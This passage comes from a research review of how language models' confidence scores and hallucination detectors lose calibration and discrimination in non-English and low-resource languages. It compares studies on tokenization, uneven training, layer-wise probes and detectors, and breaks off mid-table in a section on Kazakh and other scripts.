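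Calibration often gets worse outside English even in classification and multiple-choice tests, where researchers usually measure confidence as the probability of a single label or letter. In those cases, the number of tokens in the answer can't explain the worse calibration, though the tokenizer might still make the question harder for the model to process.

### The first measurements

In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) described the problem in mBERT and XLM-R, two older encoder models, which classify text instead of writing it. They trained each model for a task on English examples, then tested it in other languages. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, XLM-R's expected calibration error was 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in the 14 other languages and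 19.1% in Swahili. On a test of everyday cause and effect, however, mBERT's error was almost the same in English (23.4%) as in other languages (23.5%).

They then looked at which languages had the largest errors. For XLM-R on the sentence task, ECE correlated at −0.80 with the (log) amount of training text in a language, −0.88 with its grammatical similarity to English, and −0.85 with the share of its tokens that also occur in English. Scarce training text, distance from English and tokenization were therefore already correlated in 2022, and fifteen languages are too few to separate their effects.

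Much of the error was easy to remove without changing the tokenizer. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities, which makes every answer more or less confident without changing which answer comes first. When that number was chosen using only English examples, XLM-R's average ECE in the other languages fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Choosing it separately for each language, and also changing how the model was trained, reduced the average to 4.1%. This doesn't rule out the tokenizer as a cause, because a single number can compensate for a steady distortion whatever its source.

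Later work found similar results in models that generate text. *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* covers models of 110 million to 7 billion parameters. According to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), that paper found that calibration was generally worse outside English and that using calibration examples in several languages removed part of the error.

### Eight model families, up to 122 languages

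The broadest evidence comes from *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all far smaller than today's leading systems. The models took two human-translated tests, MMMLU (exam questions with four options, in 15 languages) and Belebele (a reading test, in 122 languages). Each prompt began with eight worked examples in the test's language, and the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose.

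The table shows results on MMMLU, with the 14 other languages averaged. LLaMA3 here means Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Aya is a multilingual model from Cohere.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80% | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 66% | 57% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 74% | 64% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 71% | 57% |
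| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 75% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 78% | 70% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82% | 73% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 65% | 56% |

Olmo3 is the only model whose ECE is lower outside English. The difference is slight and exists only because Olmo3 is so badly calibrated in English. Its AUROC still falls by eight points outside English.

The two Qwen models are the most direct evidence for the role of training. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages and Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 119. The gap in ECE between English and the rest shrank from 5.5 points to 1.6, which is within the margin of error of zero. Qwen3 also separates right answers from wrong ones better than Qwen2.5 in every group, but the gap in AUROC didn't shrink (8.1 points for Qwen2.5 and 8.9 for Qwen3). The two models differ in more than their languages, so the comparison is suggestive at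 best.

Meta hasn't published the mix of languages in LLaMA3's training text, so Zhou and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a stand-in. On Belebele, languages with a larger share had a higher AUROC (a correlation of 0.66) and a lower Brier score (−0.59). The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Both measures also tend to improve when a model gets more questions right.

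The amount of web text in a language can't fully explain LLaMA3's results. Japanese and Korean are plentiful online, yet its AUROC is only about 62% in each, close to Swahili's 61%. Its MMMLU results average 67% for the eight non-English languages written in Latin letters and 59% for the six in other scripts. Aya averages 68% for both groups. A model built for many languages can therefore avoid this gap, but Aya differs from LLaMA3 in its tokenizer as well as its training.

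### What a low calibration error can hide

LLaMA3's result in Yoruba looks like an exception, because its ECE there is only 8.2%, the best of any language except English. But it answers 27% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, and its AUROC is 58%. Its average confidence is 29%, which roughly matches its low accuracy. It gives right answers an average confidence of 31.5% and wrong ones 28.7%, compared with 68% and 44% in English. A safeguard that passed low-confidence answers to a person would barely separate wrong answers from right ones in Yoruba, and its developer could not tell this from the low ECE.

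Low calibration error can accompany low accuracy in other languages too. On Belebele, LLaMA3's expected calibration error is 2.1% in Lao, where its accuracy is 33%, and 13.4% in German, where its accuracy is 87%. The lower calibration error in Lao probably doesn't make the model safer to rely on in Lao than in German.

ECE also becomes meaningless when a model fails at the task altogether. LLaMA3 got 23% of the Chinese questions right, which is below chance, and Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration in such cases. Mistral got 0.1% right in Bengali, where random guessing would have scored 25%, so it can't have been choosing among the options in any normal way.

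That Bengali result also casts doubt on the size of the published calibration errors. If nearly every answer is wrong, ECE should be about the same as average confidence. Mistral's Brier score there was 11.7%, so its average confidence was at most about 34% (the square root of 0.117), but the published ECE is 49.7%. The calculation may have weighted every confidence band equally, however few answers it contained, which would exaggerate the error wherever a handful of answers fall in the upper bands. LLaMA3's fivefold gap on MMMLU is therefore less reliable than it looks. Its Belebele figures don't have this inconsistency, and they show a smaller gap (4.0% in English and an average of 10.9% over all the languages). AUROC doesn't use bands, so it isn't affected.

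### Worse judgement or harder questions?

A lower AUROC outside English could mean that a model is worse at judging its own answers in other languages. It could also mean that the questions are harder for the model in those languages, since confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones poorly on hard questions even in English.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tried to separate the two using seven open models and exam questions in English and 16 African languages. AUROC was 82% in English and 60% in the African languages, where accuracy was half as high. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the level of the African languages, the gap almost disappeared. When Grimbly instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But the models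 still answered the African-language versions less accurately at almost every level of difficulty, so this comparison was inconclusive.

Zhou and colleagues didn't adjust for accuracy in this way, so their AUROC gaps may partly or even mostly reflect harder questions. Uneven training would explain either lower accuracy or poor self-judgement, but the remedies differ. Better use of the model's internal signals might fix poor self-judgement, whereas a model that can't answer correctly in Yoruba needs more Yoruba training data.

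### Too little confidence and too much

The direction of the error differs between models. On MMMLU, LLaMA3 is underconfident outside English, where it is right 41% of the time with an average confidence of 35%. In English the figures are 61% and 59%. Aya is overconfident in every language, including English, with an average confidence of 77%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the developers' priorities. They say Meta focused on English when it trained LLaMA3 to follow instructions and respond as people prefer, so only English is well calibrated, while Aya's developers focused on covering many languages and paid less attention to calibration.

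That account is plausible, but LLaMA3's low average confidence in Japanese, 24%, may partly reflect uncertainty about how to write the answer. If the four answer letters shared all the probability, the largest share would be at least 25%, so some of the probability must have gone to other tokens. If a model splits its probability between "B" and a Japanese word, its measured confidence will be low even when it has little uncertainty about which answer is right.

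LLaMA3's shift towards underconfidence outside English also seems unusual. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models' answers in English and 13 other languages. In 301 of the 325 model-language pairs, confidence was higher relative to accuracy than in English. LLaMA3 itself becomes overconfident when it has to write out its answers. Zhou and colleagues gave it school mathematics problems and measured confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In Bengali it solved 14% of them with an ECE of 73%, so its confidence must have been very high. In English it solved 66% with an ECE of 19%.

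Uneven training alone doesn't easily explain why the same model is underconfident when it picks an answer letter and far too confident when it writes a solution. Near-certain word fragments would explain the difference, because they raise the solution's average confidence. But solutions also contain a lot of routine wording, which would raise that average in any language.

### When the best language depends on the topic

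A tokenizer splits Thai the same way whether the text is about chemistry or Thai history. If the tokenizer were the main cause of poor confidence, the model's confidence on Thai text should be poor on every subject.

*MLINGCONF* (Xue et al., 2025) in effect tested this by asking models two kinds of questions in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. On questions about general knowledge, science and arithmetic, GPT-3.5's expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over three ways of measuring confidence, was 23% in English, about 30% in Chinese, Japanese and French, and 41% in Thai. Llama 3.1 did about equally well in English and French and worse in the others. Xue and colleagues point to the larger amount of English in the training text.

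Another set of questions covered the history, geography and culture of the places where each language is spoken. Llama 3.1 tended to be more accurate and better calibrated on these questions when they were asked in the local language. This fits the training explanation well, because facts about Thailand are more likely to appear in Thai text. But the practical gain was modest. Asking each question in the local language gave an ECE of 10.3%, compared with 12.2% for asking them all in English and 40.7% for asking them all in Thai. GPT-4 generated the questions, so they may favour facts that are also well known in English.

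AUROC hardly varied across languages in Xue and colleagues' study. Its average for GPT-3.5 on the general questions was between 68% and 71% in all five languages, a far smaller spread than Zhou and colleagues found. Some of the difference may be because four of the five languages have plenty of training text and because Xue and colleagues removed questions whose translations didn't match.

### Confidence before the last layer

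If training is to blame, the damage might be visible inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA3), each of which revises a long list of numbers representing the text so far. After the last layer, the output head, a fixed grid of weights, turns that list into a probability for every token. Zhou and colleagues applied the same output head to the earlier layers:

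1. They ran the model as usual and noted its answer, for example C.
2. They took the numbers from an earlier layer and applied the output head to them, as if the model had stopped there.
3. They read off the probability of C at that layer, even if the layer itself favoured B.
4. They compared this probability with whether C was correct, and calculated the ECE for each layer.

The confidence at layer ℓ is the final answer's probability in softmax(W hₗ), where hₗ is the layer's list of numbers, W is the output head, and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

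In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best in somewhat earlier layers, starting at about layer 24 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 in Aya, and then got worse. Reading LLaMA3's confidence from layer 29 instead of the last layer cut its ECE by more than 13 points in German and 16 in Hindi. All eight model families had this late peak, as did the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA3, which has 80 layers.

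Zhou and colleagues turned this into a method called LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble). For each language, LACE uses questions with known answers to find the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer, then averages those layers' probabilities. This changes the confidence attached to the model's answer but not the answer itself. They tested the method on a separate set of MMMLU questions.

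| Source of the confidence score | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 64% | 24.4% | 68% |
| One earlier layer for all languages | 14.3% | 71% | 17.6% | 67% |
| Average of good layers, same for all languages | 11.8% | 74% | 13.1% | 69% |
| LACE | 6.0% | 73% | 11.4% | 68% |

The rise in LLaMA3's AUROC matters more than the fall in its ECE. On the 70-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 65% to 79%. Using a different layer can change how the scores rank a given set of options, which temperature scaling can't do, so the earlier layers must hold information about which answers are right that is missing from the last layer's score. Aya's AUROC didn't rise, so LACE mostly corrected the scale of its scores.

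Part of LACE's lead comes from being tailored to each language. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a last-layer score that they rescaled in the same way for all languages, and a separate correction for each language might have narrowed the gap. LACE also needs about 500 questions with known answers in each language, as well as access to the model's internal layers, which commercial interfaces don't provide. On the mathematics problems, it halved ECE in the other languages, from 38% to 19%, but raised it from 15% to 18% in English.

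### Did English-centred training reshape the last layer?

Zhou and colleagues infer that the last layers re-specialise towards English output, and that this harms confidence in other languages. They give three reasons. English is the only language that does best in the last layer. Earlier research found that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share. The models whose later training concentrated most on English have the largest gaps.

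The evidence is consistent with uneven training being the main cause but doesn't establish it. Aya has the same late peak, although its developers trained it for many languages. Zhou and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would compare the layers of one model before and after English-centred training.

An earlier layer can also look well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On a sample of the Bengali mathematics problems, LLaMA3 got 18% right, and one measure of its confidence had an ECE of 66% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. A layer that gave every answer a confidence of about 18% would also have an ECE that low. This objection doesn't apply to the MMMLU results for LLaMA3, where AUROC rose as well.

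### Confidence that rises without knowledge

A more controlled experiment changes a model's training but keeps the same tokenizer. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They took three base models, which had learned only to predict text, and instruction-tuned them on examples of requests and good responses. The three tuning datasets were mainly in widely used languages. The researchers tested the models before and after tuning on exam questions in up to 42 languages, most of them unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

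The effect was largest in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. These are its results after tuning on the OpenHermes dataset. The last column gives the results with label smoothing, a change to the tuning process.

| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Arabic | 32.9% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 35.4% | 4.7% |
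| Bengali | 30.1% | 33.2% | 6.9% | 37.3% | 4.6% |
| Amharic | 26.8% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 18.7% | 8.3% |

After tuning, accuracy rose slightly, but confidence rose much more. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy did not change. The other models changed less. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.3% to 7.1% with the same dataset. On a harder test, tuning Mistral with two of the three datasets slightly improved its calibration.

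Because the tokenizer didn't change, the new overconfidence must come from the training. This is the best evidence that training can make a model overconfident in a language missing from the training data. It is weaker evidence about why languages differ, since Gemma's ECE grew by about 30 points in Arabic and Bengali but by only 12 in Amharic, which has the least data of the three.

Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct option during training and raises the targets of the others. Normally the correct option has a target of 100% and every other option has 0%. With a smoothing rate β and K options, the correct option gets 1 − β + β/K and each of the others gets β/K. For four options and β = 0.1, these targets are 92.5% and 2.5%. Training then no longer rewards the model for pushing its confidence towards 100%, and this effect carries over to languages outside the tuning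 data. Huang and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered the average ECE for every combination of model and dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Smoothing didn't help in every language. With the Alpaca dataset, it raised Mistral's ECE in Amharic from 14% to 20%, and stronger smoothing raised it to 32%. Even where ECE falls, the score may not become more useful. After smoothing, Gemma's average entropy over the four options in Amharic was 1.88 bits, close to the 2-bit maximum, and its accuracy was 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. As with LLaMA3 in Yoruba, its uncertainty better matched its poor accuracy. Huang and colleagues didn't report AUROC, so their results don't show whether smoothing makes wrong answers easier to identify.

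## The case that a usable signal survives in every language

Uneven training and a poor tokenizer could both distort a model's output probabilities without destroying the information behind them. On this third view, the numbers inside the model still differ between right and wrong answers in Urdu or Bengali, and safeguards fail in those languages because they measure uncertainty at the wrong point or apply a cut-off that suits only English.

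### Detectors that decline more slowly than accuracy

A hallucination detector predicts whether a model's answer is false. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of detector on four open models from Mistral and Meta, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered about 2,500 short questions on each of three topics: the capital of a place, the country it is in, and its official language. They also answered multiple-choice exam questions. The questions were in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, though the exam questions weren't available in Urdu.

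- The trained detector is a small neural network. It reads the numbers in the model's last layer as the model produces the first token of its answer, and it learns from answers already marked right or wrong.
- SelfCheckGPT samples 20 more answers to the same question and measures how well their wording agrees with the main answer.
- Semantic entropy measures how much the 20 sampled answers differ in meaning.

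The table shows accuracy and then the trained detector's AUROC, averaged over the four models. Each language had its own detector, trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest.

| Test | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% / 79% | 64% / 75% | 32% / 71% | 28% / 74% | 26% / 70% |
| Countries | 78% / 84% | 51% / 90% | 34% / 76% | 28% / 82% | 27% / 79% |
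| Official languages | 81% / 83% | 74% / 86% | 41% / 83% | 31% / 82% | 38% / 86% |
| Science exams | 61% / 80% | 54% / 75% | 42% / 70% | 42% / 66% | – |
| Humanities exams | 66% / 79% | 56% / 75% | 46% / 66% | 42% / 62% | – |

On the three factual topics, accuracy in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu was between a half and two thirds lower than in English. AUROC was at most 11% lower, and for official languages in Urdu it was higher. Datta and colleagues summarise the contrast with a ratio:

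TPHR = log₁₀ ( |change in accuracy| / |change in AUROC| )

For capitals in Urdu, accuracy fell by 51 points and AUROC by 9, so the ratio is 5.7 and its base-10 logarithm is 0.75. A value above 1 would mean that accuracy fell more than ten times as far as AUROC.

### Measuring both from the level of guessing

The ratio overstates how robust the detectors are, because random guessing scores differently on accuracy and AUROC. A model that guesses capitals at random gets nearly 0% right, whereas a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%. A fall in AUROC from 79% to 70% therefore removes 9 of the detector's 29 points above chance, or about 31%.

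Here is the same calculation for four of the results, with an accuracy floor of 0% on the factual questions and 25% on the four-option exams.

| Test and language | Share of accuracy above guessing that is lost | Share of AUROC above guessing that is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Urdu | 66% | 31% |
| Countries, Urdu | 65% | 15% |
| Science exams, Bengali | 53% | 47% |
| Humanities exams, Bengali | 59% | 59% |

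The detectors still decline less than the models on factual recall. That advantage mostly disappears on the exams, and on the Bengali humanities questions the detector's signal falls exactly as fast as the model's accuracy.

Results for individual models suggest why. Mistral 7B got 23% of the Bengali science questions and 26% of the humanities questions right, about what guessing would achieve, and its detectors scored 52% and 51%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama got 64% and 63% right, and its detectors scored 75% and 72%. If a model's right answers are lucky guesses, nothing inside it can distinguish them from the wrong ones, so a signal can survive only where the model can answer some questions without guessing.

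The accuracy figures for the factual questions are also doubtful. A program marked an answer right if it contained the reference answer letter for letter. When people checked 50 of Llama 70B's answers about capitals in each language, they agreed with the program on 90% in English but only 80–82% in the other languages. Most of the disagreements outside English were correct answers with a different spelling, such as a Hindi version of "Vandalia" with one vowel changed. If all ten disputed Hindi answers were correct, Llama 70B's accuracy in Hindi would be about 64% instead of 44%. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the marking, and the detectors may partly have learned to predict which names have more than one spelling.

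### Equal detection, unequal protection

Even a detector that worked equally well in every language would miss more errors in the languages where the model is less accurate, because there would be more errors to catch. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 40% of right ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 79% allows. At the average accuracies for capitals, 1,000 questions in each language would give the following results.

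| | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 230 | 740 |
| Wrong answers the detector misses | 46 | 148 |
| Right answers it lets through | 462 | 156 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 9% | 49% |

An English speaker who sees no warning can be fairly confident in the answer, while an Urdu speaker has about an even chance of being misled. The detector would also flag more answers for deferral in Urdu (696) than in English (492). To reduce the Urdu speaker's chance of being misled to 9% without flagging more correct answers, it would have to catch about 98% of the errors. AUROC doesn't reflect these differences because it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are wrong.

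### Entropy at the first token

Datta and colleagues also measured the entropy of the models' probabilities for the first token of each answer. For Mistral 24B on capitals, the average was 0.325 in English and 1.762 in Urdu. They suggest that in a low-resource language the model must choose among many tokens it has rarely seen, which spreads out its probabilities. The detector chooses only between "right" and "wrong", so its task is equally simple in every language.

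The rise in entropy for Mistral 24B is encouraging for a safeguard, since the model became less certain where it was less accurate. Llama 8B behaved differently:

| Llama 8B | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals: accuracy | 74% | 32% | 28% | 28% |
| Capitals: first-token entropy | 0.448 | 0.461 | 1.659 | 0.606 |
| Countries: accuracy | 77% | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Countries: first-token entropy | 0.485 | 0.351 | 2.101 | 0.466 |

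A safeguard that flagged high first-token entropy would probably flag about as many of Llama's Hindi answers about capitals as English ones, although more than twice as many of the Hindi answers were marked wrong. Fragmentation could cause this if many Hindi names share a first token, as in the earlier example of the four towns. But fragmentation doesn't readily explain why the same model's entropy was so much higher in Bengali. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) used output probabilities to judge how far to trust a classifier that separates simple sentences from complex ones, and also found them less reliable in low-resource languages.

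The explanation for the detectors' stability is less convincing. Datta and colleagues' evidence is that one detector's own entropy hardly changed between English (0.300) and Urdu (0.336). But low entropy only shows that a detector is confident, and a confident detector can still be wrong. Having just two options can't explain the stability on its own either, because detectors trained only on English also have two and do badly in other languages.

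### Training a detector on English alone

A developer with thousands of checked answers in English and none in Urdu would want to reuse the English detector. The next table shows the results when Datta and colleagues tried this on the questions about capitals, with a version of the trained detector that uses the output of the model's attention mechanism.

| Detector's training data | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
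|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language being tested | 80% | 74% | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| English only | 80% | 62% | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| All five languages | 78% | 72% | 68% | 71% | 67% |

The English detector was almost useless in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For Mistral 7B in Urdu, the detector's AUROC was 41%, so it tended to rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

The models' internal states do contain a signal in Urdu, since a detector trained on Urdu finds one. Datta and colleagues illustrate how a detector trained on English can still fail on Urdu, using a single number read from inside the model. In their example, the number is around −5 for wrong answers and 5 for right ones in English, but around 10 for wrong answers and −10 for right ones in Urdu. Right and wrong answers are easy to separate within either language, but a rule learned in English gets nearly every Urdu answer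 backwards. A complete reversal like this would give an AUROC near 0%, whereas the observed 52% suggests that the pattern learned in English has little to do with the one in Urdu.

Training on all five languages together restored nearly all of the performance, but it required about 2,000 marked answers per language for each topic. Rescaling a confidence score requires fewer. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, rescaling with 500 labelled items per language cut average calibration error outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%, though 50 items brought no improvement.

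### A probe that did transfer

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, got much better results from a detector trained on one language. Theirs is a linear probe, which is simpler than a neural network. It takes the list of numbers hₗ from every layer ℓ of the model and calculates a weighted average, h̄ = Σ αₗ hₗ. It then turns this average into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = σ(v · h̄ + b)

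Training sets the layer weights αₗ, the direction v and the offset b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe reads the model's state at the last token of the finished answer.

They tested it on two 8-billion-parameter models in six languages. They trained it mainly on French and repeated the experiment with English as the training language. The first two rows below give the English-trained probe's AUROC on MKQA, a set of short factual questions. The third row uses Qwen3's average token probability over its answer, adjusted for length, which requires no training.

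| Score | English | French | Spanish | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 76% | 74% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Probe, Qwen3 8B | 78% | 77% | 79% | 74% | 70% | 78% |
| Token probability, Qwen3 8B | 80% | 80% | 81% | 82% | 79% | 81% |

The last row may be the best evidence for a surviving signal, because it comes from the ordinary output that a commercial interface could provide. Qwen3's token probabilities sorted right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all six languages, though they were badly calibrated, with calibration errors between 54% and 62%. This result is compatible with the tokenization argument, because dividing an answer's uncertainty among more tokens would disturb comparisons between languages more than comparisons between two answers in the same language. It suggests that the problem lies with thresholds, at least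 in languages with plenty of training text.

The probe's scores have a similar weakness. Llama's English-trained probe had a calibration error of 68% on Japanese answers to the MKQA questions, compared with about 10% for a probe trained on Japanese. Since Llama got 14% of those questions right, the probe's average confidence must have been around 82%. A threshold chosen in English would have missed most of the errors, even though the probe still ranked answers better than chance.

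Kyriakou and colleagues found that ranking generally got worse as the tested language became less similar to the training language. Japanese didn't follow this pattern consistently. With English training, the AUROC on Japanese was 64% for Llama and 78% for Qwen3, but with French training it was 77% for Llama and 64% for Qwen3. A developer couldn't have predicted from the language alone which combination of model and training language would work.

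*Truth from uncertainty*, an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes a second case of successful transfer, in which detectors trained only on English beat other systems by 13% in German, 10% in Chinese and 9% in Russian. Artem Shelmanov, one of the researchers, suggests that models' internal patterns during hallucination may be similar in different languages. All three languages again have a lot of text online.

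### Why the results disagree

The obvious difference between the studies is the languages they tested. Kyriakou and colleagues tested no low-resource language and expect their probe to do worse in one. But scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because Datta and colleagues' English detector also did poorly in German, with an AUROC of 62% on capitals.

The two teams also used different layers of the model. Datta and colleagues used only the last layer, because earlier work had found no benefit from others. Kyriakou and colleagues combined all the layers, then removed them from the probe a few at a time. Removing middle layers made the probe worse, while removing late ones sometimes improved its results in new languages, presumably because the probe had learned details specific to its training language. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that confidence outside English is better calibrated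 somewhat before the last layer.

The last layer mainly produces the next token, so a detector trained there may learn patterns tied to particular English words. The exam questions can be used to test this, because the first token of the answer is the same letter, A to D, in every language. On the science exams, the English-trained detector's AUROC in Bengali was 62%, only 2 points below that of a detector trained on Bengali. On questions about capitals, where the answer begins with a piece of a Bengali name, the gap was 15 points. Both comparisons used the same models, layer and languages.

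German fits the same pattern. The English detector scored 12 points lower than the German one on capitals, which often have the same name in both languages. The gap was 26 points on countries, whose names usually differ (such as "Germany" and "Deutschland").

Timing seems to matter less. Kyriakou and colleagues ranked answers better when they read the model after its answer than before it. Datta and colleagues read it at the first token, but when they averaged the last layer's numbers over up to ten tokens of the answer, the English detector still scored only 59% on capitals in Hindi and 58% in Urdu.

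The most likely explanation is that the signal is more similar across languages in the model's middle layers than at its end. The missing experiment is to train a middle-layer probe on English and test it on the same Hindi, Bengali and Urdu questions.

### French, Bangla and Amharic

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) extends this kind of detection to a much scarcer language. Its detector uses summary statistics from 32 layers, such as the size and spread of the numbers in each, along with the model's next-token probabilities. A neural network condenses these measurements, and six classifiers then vote on whether the answer is false. These are its AUROC scores with Mistral 7B on two sets of questions, next to those of the best rival method in each language.

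| Language | HaluEval | Best rival | TriviaQA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 85.1% |
| French | 96.2% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 81.3% |
| Bangla (Bengali) | 89.1% | 78.4% | 87.6% | 69.2% |
| Amharic | 78.5% | 62.3% | 75.8% | 54.1% |

A score of 76–79% in Amharic is remarkable for a model that saw very little of the language. The drop from English is still steep, with the margin above guessing about 40% smaller. Using only the last layer lowered the detector's English score by about 5 points, which is further evidence that other layers hold useful information.

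However, Alvi and colleagues tested the detector on ready-made answers, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had translated from English, rather than on the model's own. They checked whether the model's internal state differed between true and false answers. This tests whether a model can distinguish true from false answers it is given in Amharic, but a safeguard has to detect uncertainty in what the model is writing itself.

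The TriviaQA test may also have been too easy, because the right answers came from the original dataset while a small Google model wrote all the wrong ones. A detector could score well by recognising the small model's style. This setup might also explain why average token probability and entropy did worse than chance in English, at 41–50%, since a model may well assign higher probability to another model's fluent mistake than to a terse correct answer. Those low scores are therefore weak evidence against token probabilities, which did much better when Qwen3 generated its own answers. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the detector saw training examples in each language, so its results don't show whether a detector can transfer from English to Amharic.

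### Detectors that need only the text

For closed models, outside developers have to rely on sampled answers. Datta and colleagues found a signal this way too, but a weaker one.

| AUROC, average of four models | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, capitals | 74% | 70% | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| Semantic entropy, capitals | 71% | 64% | 59% | 61% | 59% |
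| Semantic entropy, official languages | 68% | 66% | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy, humanities exams | 61% | 62% | 57% | 56% | – |

On questions about capitals, semantic entropy's margin above guessing is less than half as large in Urdu as in English, but on questions about official languages it does equally well in both. Variant spellings may explain the drop on capitals. If the program that groups the answers treats two spellings of one town as different towns, matching answers are counted as disagreement. This mistake is less likely with official languages, because a country has far fewer plausible official languages than a county has plausible towns.

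These methods also judge an answer as a whole. A 2025 competition, SemEval Task 3, instead asked participants to mark the false passages in answers written in several languages, which would be more useful to someone reading a long reply.

### Reasoning in English about a question in another language

Another option is to keep the detector unchanged and change the language the model reasons in. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages, using models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. When the prompt told the model to reason in English about a question in a low-resource language, the uncertainty estimates improved substantially, and the gap between low- and high-resource languages closed.

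Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models mostly understand questions in low-resource languages but have trouble writing in them. The result shows that the model extracted enough from the question to reason about it. If it had misunderstood, reasoning in English would have produced a confident answer to a different question.

It is less clear why the uncertainty estimates improved. Switching to English gives the model a language it was trained on far more and replaces word fragments with whole-word tokens, so both of the other explanations predict an improvement. The switch may also raise accuracy, and Grimbly's results suggest that higher accuracy alone would make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

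Models also understand some languages and subjects poorly. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to reason in English. Letting them reason for longer improved their mathematics in other languages, but they still struggled with low-resource ones. In *MultiNRC* (2025), a test written by native speakers, translating questions into English helped models with mathematics but made almost no difference to questions that depend on local culture. Reasoning in English can't supply cultural knowledge that a model never learned.

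Alfarano and colleagues measured uncertainty best with token probabilities in smaller models and by asking the model to state its confidence in larger ones. The result for larger models helps developers who use commercial models without access to log-probabilities, because they can still ask the model how confident it is.

English reasoning is also likely to be cheaper, since it takes fewer tokens, but it disadvantages people who don't read English. A Bengali-speaking patient who wants to know why a chatbot advised against a medicine would find the explanation in a foreign language, and so might the local health worker who has to review a doubtful case. The model could translate its reasoning, but it would be writing in the language it handles badly. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the final answer is a letter. In an ordinary conversation, the confidence score would apply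 to the English conclusion, so a mistake in translating it into Bengali could reach the patient with a high score attached.

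## Tests that separate token splitting from lack of training

Fragmentation and scarce training text usually go together, so we can't tell from a correlation between either one and poor confidence scores which is the cause. In *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream*, Kamali (2026) blames the tokenizer, arguing that a language with a better one would need less training text. But Kamali concedes that no study has cleanly traced bad splitting to worse reasoning in models of equal size. Such a study would have to change how text is split while keeping the training the same.

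### One language in two scripts

Kazakh can be written in Cyrillic or Latin letters. A question means the same in both, but the tokenizer splits it differently. In *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, Galyukshev and Alimova (2026) tested four such languages as part of a larger study of Turkic languages. They gave 11 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, multiple-choice exam questions in 14 combinations of language and script, including English and Russian for comparison. For each of the four languages, the questions in the two scripts differed only in their letters.

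| Language | Scripts compared | Average difference in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | Cyrillic and Latin | Cyrillic 7.6 points higher | 0.04 |
| Uzbek | Latin and Cyrillic | Latin 2.7 points higher | 0.07 |
| Crimean Tatar | Latin and Cyrillic | Latin 2.5 points higher | 0.06 |
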